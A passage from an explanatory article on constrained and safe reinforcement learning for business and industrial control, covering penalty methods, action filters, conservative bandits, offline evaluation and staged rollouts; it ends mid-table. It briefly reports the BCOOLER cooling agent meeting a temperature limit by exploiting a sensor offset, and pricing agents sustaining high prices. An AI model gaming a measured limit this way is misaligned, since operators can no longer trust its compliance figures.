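Adding a constraint can also make an agent worse. In a second task, agents adjusted customers' flexible electricity use to reduce the energy lost in a local network while keeping voltages within a safe band. An agent trained only to reduce losses cut them by 34%, with about 0.0003 voltage violations per step. The Lagrangian agent cut losses by only 16% and had some fifty times as many violations, about 0.017 per step. Lower losses seem to have coincided with safe voltages here, so the first agent had little to gain from breaking the limit. Pan and colleagues explain that once violations became rare, the Lagrangian agent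 had little data for setting the penalty on them, and it settled on an overcautious policy. The limit of zero may have contributed, because measured violations can never fall below zero, so the ordinary update can raise the penalty but never lower it.

### One price for thousands of videos

A single penalty for exceeding a limit works even less well when the limit is much harder to meet in some cases than in others. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) adapted MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm known for board games, to compress videos. The agent chooses how strongly to compress each frame, aiming for the best picture quality while keeping the video's bitrate (bits per second) at or below a target. It has to plan ahead, because bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a fast scene at the end.

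A video of a person talking easily meets a bitrate target that a football match can barely reach, so the right penalty for exceeding the target differs from video to video. When the researchers tried a Lagrangian version, it exceeded the target on 25.83% of videos, nearly always by more than 5%. On most of the remaining videos it left much of the available bitrate unused, and it came within 5% of the target on fewer than 1% of all videos.

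Their solution was to make the agent compete with its own past results. For every training video and target, the system keeps a running average of the agent's picture quality and of how far it exceeded the target. If the new attempt or the average is over the target, the agent wins only if its new excess is no larger than the average. If both are within the target, it wins if the picture quality is at least as good as the average. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns −1. For example, if an agent that has been meeting a target of 500 now uses 510, it loses no matter how much the picture quality improves.

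The researchers tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips at nine targets. They compared it with the standard rate control in libvpx, a widely used video encoder.

| Method | Over the target at all | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| MuZero agent | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| Lagrangian version | 25.83% | 25.49% | 0.68% |

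The MuZero agent also needed 4.72% fewer bits than the incumbent for the same quality. A variant that was given extra reward for saving bits needed 6.28% fewer and exceeded the target on 16.10% of videos. DeepMind later reported an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic.

The competition discourages violations but does not prevent them, and one video in five still exceeded its target. This is acceptable for video because a small excess does little harm. The method also requires the agent to compress each training video several times at each target, and a firm cannot repeat a day of real sales in this way.

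### Filters that check each action

A filter checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. It can block an action and make the agent choose another, or change it to the nearest permitted one. If a warehouse has room for 100 units, with 65 on the shelf and 20 on the way, the filter reduces any order above 15 to 15. This works from the first day of training, whatever the agent has learned, provided the stock count is right and customers don't return goods.

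Agents that have to learn a limit tend to break it before they learn it. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of simulated planning problems, includes an inventory task with a limit on order size. Constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method quickly reduced violations of this limit, and most of the other methods eventually got close to zero. A one-line filter could have prevented all of these violations, because the agent chooses the order size directly.

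Filtering actions is harder when the limit applies to a future state, such as the temperature in 15 minutes. The filter then needs a model to predict the result, and its guarantee is only as good as the model. It also has to predict far enough ahead, because an action can be harmless for the next few minutes and still leave the agent with no safe choice an hour later. Some methods from control engineering allow only actions after which the system can remain safe indefinitely, but they need a trustworthy model of the system.

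Filters that correct an agent's actions can reduce constraint violations even when they are imperfect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected the agent's actions. It had far fewer temperature violations than an agent with a penalty in its reward, though the imitation may explain part of the difference.

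### BCOOLER: filtering by prediction

The best-documented filter in a working business system is the one in BCOOLER, an agent that controls cooling equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of BCOOLER in two commercial facilities, a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent set 12 controls, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, and its reward was the negative of the energy used. The existing controller was a set of rules from Trane, which makes building management systems.

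The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on sensor readings. It could guarantee that it met the action limits by never proposing a forbidden setting. The sensor readings also depended on the weather and the building, so the agent could only predict whether they would stay within their limits. Luo and colleagues considered a penalty for violating the sensor limits, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large it should be.

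The agent generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings at each step. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, then predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each limited sensor over the next 15 minutes. For a maximum, the filter kept a combination only if:

average prediction + α × standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

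The researchers set the margin α to 1, so the filter added one standard deviation to the networks' average prediction. Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F. If the networks predict 44.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total is 44.7 and the filter keeps the combination. If they predict 44.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the total is 45.2 and the filter discards it, even though the average prediction is below the limit. The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried another promising combination that had passed the filter.

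Control went back to Trane's rules if nothing passed or if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. People could also switch the agent off at any time. An operator had to turn it on again by hand.

Even with this margin, a combination that only just passed would have about a 16% chance of breaking the limit if prediction errors followed a bell curve with the stated standard deviation. The networks can also agree with one another and all be wrong. This nearly happened because Trane's rules had kept many settings almost constant, so the early networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and the state of the plant. Their predictions fitted the records well but were useless for telling a safe setting from an unsafe one. The team found the problem by changing one setting and checking whether the predictions changed sensibly. They fixed it by choosing the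 networks' inputs more carefully, and later by training only on data from the agent's own, more varied decisions.

The 15-minute horizon was also too short for deciding how many chillers to run. Chillers, the large machines that cool the water, are not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the team left that decision to a hand-written rule.

Each trial lasted three months, with control alternating daily between the agent and Trane's rules. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand and found energy savings of 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The agent met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. The savings therefore did not come from noticeably more violations, but the filter did not make the plant safer either. The trials took place between seasons, and the agent saved less on hot days with high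 demand, when the equipment ran close to its capacity and the limits probably left it the least room to adjust.

Much of the work went into writing the limits down. The building managers could easily recognize unacceptable situations, but they had never had to list them all. Some limits contradicted one another, so no combination passed the filter. The team had to relax other limits because they were so strict that Trane's rules broke them too.

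Compliance with a temperature limit is also judged by a sensor reading, which may differ from the actual temperature. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main pipe to its limit of 45°F. This saved energy and met the limit as written. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behavior would have made the water too warm, and neither the filter nor the violation statistics would have shown it.

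*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report of larger savings, 14% to 21%, from an agent trained on recorded data and used in a working data center. Designers of newer systems also plan more checks before an agent takes control. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator for liquid-cooled data centers, is meant to be followed by tests on a small physical rig and then in "shadow mode", where the agent receives live data and the system records its decisions without carrying them out. Shadow mode can show how often an agent would choose a forbidden setting, but not how hot the water would have become under the agent's settings, because the old controller is still running the plant.

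## Exploring with real customers and real money

Shadow mode cannot show the results of an agent's choices, so the agent eventually has to try them on real equipment, customers or budgets. Safe exploration means keeping losses or violations within a stated bound while the agent learns from these trials.

### Three different promises

Methods that go by this name offer different guarantees. Some guarantee that the agent will never enter a forbidden state, such as water above 45°F. Others guarantee that its earnings will never fall more than a set fraction, say 10%, below what the incumbent would have earned. A third kind limits only the total cost of learning over the whole period, so it allows a terrible first week if the later weeks are good enough.

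An agent can satisfy one of these guarantees and violate another. In the inventory task of *SafeOR-Gym*, one actor-critic agent with a Lagrangian penalty finished training with no violations but a reward of −14,387. A simple rule of ordering a fixed quantity whenever stock fell to a threshold earned 10,949, within 2.8% of the best possible result. The best of the safe learning methods earned about 7,599, 31% less than the rule. A firm that already used the rule and could afford to earn at most 10% less would have had to reject all of these methods.

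### Saving up for an experiment

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but cannot let revenue fall more than 10% behind its current level at any time. Ordinary bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, when they have the least data. A conservative bandit experiments only when its guaranteed earnings so far are enough to keep revenue within that limit even in the worst case.

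Suppose a shop earns an average of 100 a day at its usual price and wants to keep at least 90% of that. It is considering a new price that, for all it knows, might earn nothing. Each day at the usual price adds 10 to the amount the shop can risk on the new price, and a day at the new price could use up 90.

| Day | Guaranteed total if the shop tests today | Required total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
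| 1 | 0 | 90 | Usual price |
| 5 | 400 | 450 | Usual price |
| 9 | 800 | 810 | Usual price |
| 10 | 900 | 900 | New price |
| 11 | 900 | 990 | Usual price |
| 20 | 1,800 | 1,800 | New price |

In the table, the first test was too noisy to rule out very low earnings, so the agent still counts that day as zero. Suppose after the second test it can be confident that the new price earns at least 60 a day on average. It now counts both test days at 60, which raises the guaranteed total to 1,920, or 120 more than required. Another test would use up at most 30 of that surplus, so the agent can run four in a row. If the guaranteed daily average later passes 90, the agent can charge the new price indefinitely.

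With several alternatives, the agent goes through the same steps each day:

1. From the results so far, calculate a range that very probably contains each option's average earnings.
2. Pick the option whose range has the highest top. This favors options that look good and options the agent knows little about.
3. Add up the bottom of the range for every past choice and for today's candidate.
4. If the sum is at least (1 − α) × days so far × the incumbent's average, use the candidate. Otherwise use the incumbent.

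Here α is the fraction the firm is willing to lose, 0.1 in the example. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to earnings that depend on the situation, such as the type of customer, and describes α as a measure of how much risk the manager will take.

Wu and colleagues prove that this caution adds a cost that is roughly proportional to the number of alternatives divided by α and grows very slowly with time. A simpler plan is to use the incumbent until the savings cover the worst-case cost of learning, then experiment freely. That plan multiplies the ordinary cost of learning instead of adding to it. In simulations where the incumbent earned 0.5 and the best alternative 0.6, Wu and colleagues' algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no limit.

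The guarantee concerns average earnings, so actual earnings can still fall more than 10% behind after a rainy week. It also assumes that each option's average stays the same and that today's choice does not affect tomorrow's earnings. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) drops the second assumption and points out that returning to the incumbent may not immediately rebuild the allowance. For example, if a week of high prices has driven customers away, the shop will not earn 100 on its first day back at the old price.

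*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead requires every round to earn a set fraction of the incumbent's reward, so the agent cannot use surplus from earlier rounds to offset a loss. Under this rule, the shop above could never test its new price. It could try only prices it already had reason to believe would earn at least 90, which in practice probably means small changes.

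*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead lets the expected total loss relative to the incumbent grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million makes the permitted shortfall a thousand times as large under a 10% rule, but only about twice as large under a logarithmic limit. The limit holds on average rather than in every run, and the method relies on an incumbent that already uses every option some of the time.

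### Expanding outward from known safe settings

A conservative bandit can recover from a day of poor results, but not from physical damage such as a burnt-out compressor. When there are physical limits, the usual approach is safe optimization, which starts from settings known to be safe and gradually tests settings further from them.

The agent fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process. For every setting, the model predicts a result and a margin of error, which is small near settings the agent has tested and larger further away. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) counts an untested setting as safe if some known safe setting satisfies:

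guaranteed safety margin at the known setting − L × distance to the new setting ≥ 0

L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change. Suppose a chiller set to 42°F keeps the main pipe at least 2°F below its limit, and raising the setting by one degree warms the pipe by at most 2°F. Then settings up to 43°F are safe. If the agent tests 43°F and finds that the margin there is at least 1°F, it can go on to 43.5°F. The steps get shorter as the pipe approaches its limit.

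*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a method for tuning the controls of a small drone. The method considers only safe settings that might be the best or whose results might show that more settings are safe. It tests whichever of these has the most uncertain result.

The guarantee depends heavily on L. If the pipe can warm by 3°F per degree, the first step to 43°F could break the limit. The agent can also miss the best setting. *BOATS* (2024) notes that the search may never reach a safe region if unsafe settings lie between it and the starting point. Old tests become less reliable if equipment wears or the weather changes, so *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) subtracts a further margin for change over time.

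When actions have lasting effects, each step must be safe and also leave the agent a safe way to recover. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) lets the agent visit a state only if it can get there and back safely. This matters for systems like BCOOLER's chillers, which have a two-hour switching limit. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent instead hands control to a cautious existing policy before its predictions become too uncertain. This resembles BCOOLER's fallback to the old controller, but this method has a proof, which relies on assumptions about the existing policy and the agent's model.

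### Recent results for prices, bids and stock

Most recent work on business decisions limits the total cost of learning. *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024) studies a seller who sees some characteristics of each customer before setting a price. The seller experiments broadly on the first √T × log T of T customers, then makes only small changes around the price that looks best. The first phase covers about 920 of 10,000 customers (9%), or about 13,800 of a million (1.4%). Total lost revenue grows roughly with the square root of the number of customers, the usual rate, provided that customers are varied enough and the best price depends on their characteristics. The result does not limit how much the seller loses in the first phase, when a new business may be least able to afford it.

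*No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (2025) takes a similar approach for an advertiser that wants a minimum return on its spending. The agent first learns how likely each bid is to win, then bids using a cautious version of its estimates. The analysis bounds both the value the advertiser loses and the total amount by which it misses its target return. The method therefore allows some violations of the target, which a conservative bandit would try to avoid.

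*InvEvolve* avoids live experiments by testing ordering rules on replayed records. Language models write the rules in readable form, and a rule goes into use only if a statistical test certifies it as safe. The guarantee on a rule's performance includes separate terms for statistical error and for differences between the replayed data and live conditions. More records would reduce the statistical error but would not help if next month's demand differs from all of them.

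### Meta: small changes to bids, then offline training

Meta's automated bidders spend advertisers' money. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn that at some companies' scale, even a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, so they never let an untrained agent bid.

The existing controller is a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable parameters. Once a minute, it computes a single bid from summary figures about a campaign, such as the share of the budget already spent. For each ad opportunity, the auction system then scales that bid by the predicted chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. Each campaign is one episode, and the reward is the value of the auctions it wins.

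Records from this controller alone would not show what happens when it bids more or less than usual, so for two weeks Meta multiplied each bid on a small share of its traffic by a random factor. The factor had a standard deviation of 5%, which kept about 95% of these bids within 10% of the usual bid. Meta varied bids proportionally because they differ by several orders of magnitude between campaigns. Adding the same random amount to every bid would swamp the small ones and barely affect the large ones.

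The random bids reduced performance by about 0.5%, which was close to the most that Meta would accept. If they covered 5% of traffic, the total loss would equal 0.05% of one week's performance across the whole system. An improvement of 0.17%, like the one Meta later measured, would make up for this loss in about two days, leaving aside the cost of engineering. If the random bids had covered all traffic, making up for the loss would have taken about six weeks.

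The experiment produced records of about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. Korenkevych and colleagues then trained an actor-critic agent on these records alone. The actor used the existing formula for its average bid and started from the existing parameters. The critic was a neural network that could use more information about the campaign, because it would never have to run in the live system. The team trained it for 300,000 steps before updating the actor, so that its estimates would already fit the records when those updates began.

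An agent trained offline can't test its critic's estimates by trying new actions. Suppose the usual bid is 10 and the critic correctly values it at 100, but mistakenly values a bid of 14 at 130. The actor would move toward 14 because of this error, and the records would contain practically no evidence to correct it, since 14 is eight standard deviations from the usual bid. An agent trained online would try a bid of 14 and learn from the result that the estimate was wrong.

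To prevent this, Meta used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the critic's training:

penalty = weight × (soft maximum of the estimated values of all bids within 50% of the usual one − average estimated value of bids like those in the records)

A soft maximum is a smooth function that depends mostly on the highest values. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the critic's estimates for attractive bids that the records don't support, such as 14, while keeping its estimates for familiar bids high. The actor is then less likely to move far from what Meta has tried.

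In Meta's simulator, training was unstable with a penalty weight of 0 or 0.01, and the policy hardly changed with a weight of 1. At 0.1, the gain stayed above 0.5% after 400,000 training steps. Meta used 0.1 for the real records.

After training, Meta discarded both neural networks and put only the new parameter values into the existing formula, so the live system ran as before and engineers could still explain its bids. Meta compared the new parameters with the old ones in two one-week tests, each covering about 50 billion ad impressions. The new parameters raised the main performance measure by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%) in the first test and 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%) in the second, which took place after the launch. Revenue also rose in both tests.

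The real gain was only about a third of the simulated one. If campaigns from both groups bid in the same auctions, some of that gain may have been taken from the comparison group, and the second test would not reveal this. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that their caution limits what the agent can gain. It cannot find a policy that the old formula cannot express, and offline training is reliable only close to the policy that produced the records. Other pricing agents had similar limits. Tmall's started from specialists' logged decisions, and the Shanghai hotels' moved at most one step from the discount that looked best.

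Meta's system has no theorem like the one for conservative bandits. The firm limited the loss by measuring it, keeping the changes small and restricting the share of traffic affected.

### Who pays for a price experiment

The performance measure in Meta's tests approximates the value of the ads that campaigns win, so the half-percent loss fell largely on the advertisers whose bids Meta varied. In a price experiment, customers can bear the cost, often without knowing it.

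In September 2025, three advocacy and journalism groups tested prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how 437 volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same time. The researchers could use results from 193 of them. Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%, and basket totals differed by about 7% on average. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not explain the differences.

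This fits Instacart's account that retailers were running short tests in which Instacart assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal data. *Same Cart Different Price* estimates that the differences could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four, or 7% of its typical grocery spending. Instacart calls the figure "completely wrong" because it extrapolates from short random tests to a whole year. The objection is reasonable, since a family that pays more in one test may pay less in the next. But the researchers found groups of shoppers whose prices matched across the whole basket, so high and low prices did not always cancel out within one shopping trip. They observed each shopper only once, so they could not tell whether the same families kept paying more.

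The study also does not show whether the tests raised prices on average. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a price of $4.89 for a box of crackers, and the rest saw between $3.99 and $4.69. If the normal price was $4.89, some shoppers got a discount, but if it was $4.59, most saw a higher price than normal.

The tests were not shown to involve a learning agent. They used software called Eversight, and Instacart's *Empowering world class brands and retailers* advertises that AI can automatically design, run and evaluate price experiments within limits set by the retailer. That description names no learning algorithm and does not establish that a program chose later prices based on earlier results. But a learning agent would need the same kind of price variation, so the question of fairness applies to it too.

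*Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* defends such tests by arguing that firms do not know their demand curves and need random variation to learn them. Random assignment answers the charge of profiling, but not the objection that shoppers never agreed to take part. Instacart says on its product page that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment." James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, cites a survey in which 72% of recent Instacart users opposed charging different users different prices for any reason.

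Instacart ended all item price tests in December 2025, though retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. Experiments that vary prices by store charge shoppers in the same store the same price, but they give noisier results because stores differ in other ways. A firm could also test only price cuts, so that nobody pays more than usual, but it would learn nothing about higher prices.

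US regulators have focused on personal data. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy against individualized prices, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026). In October the commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. James notes that the orders are not a finding of wrongdoing. A rule against using personal data may not cover random tests.

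Safe exploration would not protect these shoppers either, because its guarantees limit only the firm's losses. If a retailer raises the price of crackers by 30 cents and sales don't fall, every buyer pays 30 cents more. A conservative bandit would add the extra revenue to its allowance and could use it for further experiments.

### Why a loss limit does not stop collusion

These limits also fail to prevent collusion, for the same reason. In the standard pricing experiment, each firm earns 0.223 per period at the Nash price. A limit set 10% below that would require average earnings of at least 0.201. Two agents that settle at a price of 1.78 earn 0.323 each, well above that minimum. Their customers pay more, but the limit only guards against losses to the firms.

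The limit can even help keep prices high. Suppose a firm adopts a conservative agent when both sellers already charge 1.78. The agent must earn at least 90% of 0.323, or 0.291. If it starts a lasting return to competition, it will earn only 0.223 per period, and its allowance will shrink by 0.068 each period. Once the allowance runs out, the agent must return to the high price. The incumbent's earnings are also no longer a fixed standard, because the old price will earn less if the rival has cut its price.

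Too little experimenting is one cause of high prices, so limiting the size of experiments also carries a risk. An experiment small enough to protect the firm may be too small to show that a lower price would increase profit.

To protect customers, a limit would have to count their losses as a separate cost, for example by capping the average price. Setting that cap would require an estimate of the competitive price, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to adopt such a cap voluntarily.

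## Choosing a policy from recorded decisions

Live experiments cost money, which often comes from customers or advertisers, so a firm would like to reject bad policies before trying them. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how much a new policy would earn. The firm can then limit live tests to the policies that look promising.

Records of past decisions can mislead because the circumstances that led to a decision may also have affected its result. Suppose a hotel manager offers discounts mostly on nights with few early bookings. Discounted nights then earn less in the records, even if every discount raised revenue. An analyst can correct for this if the records include early bookings, but not if the manager acted on something nobody wrote down, such as a canceled conference. The analyst also needs past examples of the actions that the new policy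 would take. A hotel that has never offered 40% off has no direct evidence of what that discount would earn.

### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

A fitted value model uses the records to estimate what each action tends to earn in each state, including later rewards. Fitting starts at the last step and works backward, adding each step's reward to the estimated value of following the new policy from the next step on. If the model has the wrong form, its estimates will be wrong no matter how many records are used.

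Importance weighting needs no such model. It gives more weight to recorded sequences of decisions that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action / old policy's probability of it)

Suppose a shop has charged 10 or 12 at random, with equal probability, and is considering always charging 12. A day at 12 has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and a day at 10 has a ratio of 0. Each record's weight is the product of its daily ratios, so a two-day record with both days at 12 gets a weight of 4. About one in 1,024 ten-day records gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get 0. The weights still average 1 and the estimate is right on average, but the variance of the weights rises from 3 for two days to 1,023 for ten.

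Rawat shows the effect with twelve four-step records of decisions about when to replace an engine. The old policy had chosen each action half the time, and only one record matched the new policy at every step. The estimate was therefore 16 times that record's return, divided by 12, or 2.97. The true value was 2.05, and without that record the estimate would have been zero.

The doubly robust method starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is:

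estimate = model's prediction for the new policy + average of [weight × (actual reward − model's prediction for the recorded action)]

Suppose the shop earns about 100 a day at a price of 12, but the model predicts 90. In four recorded days, the shop charged 12 three times and earned 95, 100 and 105. Importance weighting gives 2 × 300 / 4 = 150, which is far too high because the shop charged 12 more often than expected. The doubly robust estimate is 90 + 2 × (5 + 10 + 15) / 4 = 105.

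This estimate is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends it to sequences of decisions. On ten-step engine records, the extended estimate had a typical error of 0.36, compared with 4.96 for importance weighting. An estimate that is right on average can still be too inaccurate to use. In another of Rawat's simulations, the doubly robust estimate had no clear bias when the model was right and the probabilities were wrong, but its typical error was 6.4, compared with 0.76 when both were right.

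Long sequences are the main difficulty for any method that multiplies ratios. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can double with every added step. Estimates of the variance can also fail to reveal the problem. In one of Rawat's examples, the true variance of the weights was about 73,000 at 32 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. But the variance Rawat estimated from 100,000 simulated records was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the records with enormous weights were too rare to appear. Weighting each state by how often the two policies would visit it, instead of weighting whole sequences, kept the variance of those weights to about 6 at 64 steps. This works only if the state includes everything from the past that matters.

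Many firms' records lack the randomness that weighting needs. Elmachtoub, Gupta and Zhao (2023) point out in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* that firms often set past prices with little experimentation or by a fixed rule. Their method can still use such records because it picks the estimate with the smallest worst-case error across a set of plausible revenue curves. Its accuracy depends on whether the true curve is in that set.

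### Ranking six discount policies

Rawat tested all three methods in the simulated market from the first section, where 40 customers arrive one after another and judge each discount against the average of past ones. The task was to rank six policies from records alone: full price, a fixed 5% discount, a fixed 10% discount, random discounts, the myopic incumbent and a policy trained offline. Full price was the best policy and the myopic incumbent was the worst, with a difference in value of 0.34.

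Each method used 500 records of 40 customers. The records came from one of three sources. In the first, the firm chose every discount at random. In the second, it followed the myopic policy but chose the discount at random 30% of the time. In the third, each record came from one of seven past policies, again with random discounts 30% of the time. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, averaged over ten repetitions. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

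| Method | Random discounts | Myopic incumbent | Seven past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value model | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.42 |
| Importance weighting | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0.03 |

The fitted model ranked the six policies no better than chance when the recorded discounts had been set at random, which is probably how a careful experimenter would have set them. The policy it picked was worth 0.21 less than the best one on average, and choosing one of the six at random would have lost about 0.20. With records from seven past policies, the loss was 0.04.

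Random discounts failed because they kept the running average discount within a narrow range. If the six possible discounts were evenly spaced from 0 to 25%, their average was 12.5%, and after 20 customers the running average would almost never have been below 5%. The full-price policy, which also discounted at random 30% of the time in this test, would bring that average down to about 4%. It spent three-quarters of its time at averages lower than 99% of those in the random records. Those records contained many full-price offers, but nearly all were made to customers used to discounts. The model therefore undervalued the full-price policy by 0.23 and overvalued the myopic one by 0.19, enough to rank the worst policy above the best.

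Importance weighting failed because almost no random sequence of 40 discounts resembles a steady policy. For the full-price policy, the 500 random records contained about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted records. The records from the seven past policies, which included the full-price policy, contained as much information as 69 equally weighted records.

According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), records need to cover only the states and actions that the policy in question would reach, not every possible policy. A firm can therefore learn more by keeping each of several discount levels in place for a while than by randomizing every offer. But old records may be less useful than Rawat's mixture suggests, because a real firm's past policies ran at different times. If the firm last charged full price during a boom, the model's estimate of that policy may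 include the effect of the boom.

### Replacing the incumbent only on strong evidence

An estimate alone does not tell a firm how likely a new policy is to be worse than the old one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower bound that the policy's true value will exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, multiply each by its importance weight, and cap the results at a value c. With n records and an allowed error rate δ, the bound is:

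average − √(2 × variance × ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3 × (n − 1))

Capping the weighted returns can only lower their average, so it cannot make a bad policy look good. It also makes the lower bound on the policy's performance far more useful. In a standard test problem with 100,000 records, the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed weighted return was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Allowing for the largest possible value gave a lower bound of −129,703, while capping at around 100 gave a lower bound of 0.154.

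The same researchers built a procedure for replacing policies on this bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015):

1. Use a fifth of the records to search for one promising policy.
2. Use the remaining records to calculate a lower bound on its value.
3. If the bound is at least as high as a minimum set by the firm, such as the incumbent's estimated value, adopt the new policy. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

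The split matters because searching and testing on the same records favors policies that did well on them by luck. If a firm tests two bad policies, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%.

The procedure can need a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues simulated an advertising system using data from a large company's website, where each visitor saw up to 20 ads. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, which is 12% more. The procedure needed about 2 million visitor records to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. If clicks are independent, an ordinary randomized trial with about 11,000 visitors in each group would detect that difference four times out of five. The offline test is still attractive if the records already exist, because no visitors have to be shown ads chosen by an untested policy.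 That site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but few shops could supply 2 million records.

Methods that make slightly stronger assumptions can work with fewer records. On the standard test problem, the strict bound needed about 900 records to find a safe improvement. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the records, supported improvements with as few as 50. Bootstrapping has no exact guarantee, but in these experiments Thomas and colleagues found that bad policies passed less than 1% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

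Every version assumes that the future will resemble the past. The risk of accepting a bad policy also grows each time a firm repeats the procedure. The original paper gave the chance of ever accepting one as at most twice the error rate, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this limit to the error rate times the number of rounds. With an error rate of 5% per round, the risk over ten rounds is up to 50%.

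A test that makes the current policy hard to replace does so even when that policy is bad. With the random records from Rawat's market, the lower bound for the full-price policy would almost certainly have been too low to pass, so the firm would have kept the worst of the six policies. When the existing records are not enough to choose between policies, the firm has to collect new ones.

### Releasing a policy in stages

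A firm can begin by running the new policy in shadow mode, in which the existing policy still makes the decisions. The firm can then see whether the new policy crashes, responds slowly or chooses forbidden actions, and how often the two policies disagree.

The firm can then limit any loss by giving the new policy a small share of traffic, as Meta did with its random bids. The new records also improve the estimate. In the advertising simulation, the lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077 with 2 million records, barely above the old policy's 0.0765, and Thomas and colleagues thought such a small assured gain might not justify the cost of switching. With 3 million more records, the bound rose to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for a million visitors, which raised the bound to about 0.081 and supported keeping the new policy.

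When both groups would share drivers, stock or customers' expectations, the firm can run a switchback experiment instead, as DiDi did. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a trade-off between switching policies often, which exposes both to similar conditions, and running each for longer, which lets the effects of the previous policy fade.

In Rawat's market, those effects would fade slowly. If 20 customers have received discounts averaging 12.5%, another 20 at full price lower the running average only to 6.25%. In a trial that switched after every 20 customers, the full-price policy's results would reflect expectations that the old policy had created. Analysts can discard the first part of each period, as BCOOLER's analysts did with the two hours after each change of controller. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) offers a test for whether decisions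 more than a given number of periods ago still affect results. The test can show that effects last at least a certain time, but not that they end then.

At every stage, the firm should keep the incumbent policy ready to take over and decide in advance what will trigger the switch back, such as a fall in profit or too many violations. It should also keep recording the probability of each action so that it can use the trial's data to evaluate the next policy.

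### What one firm's records cannot show about rivals

Suppose two shops compete for a fixed number of customers, and each can run one of two promotions. Shop A's records show its share of customers for three of the four combinations:

| | B runs promotion 1 | B runs promotion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A runs promotion 1 | 25% | 50% |
| A runs promotion 2 | No records | 75% |

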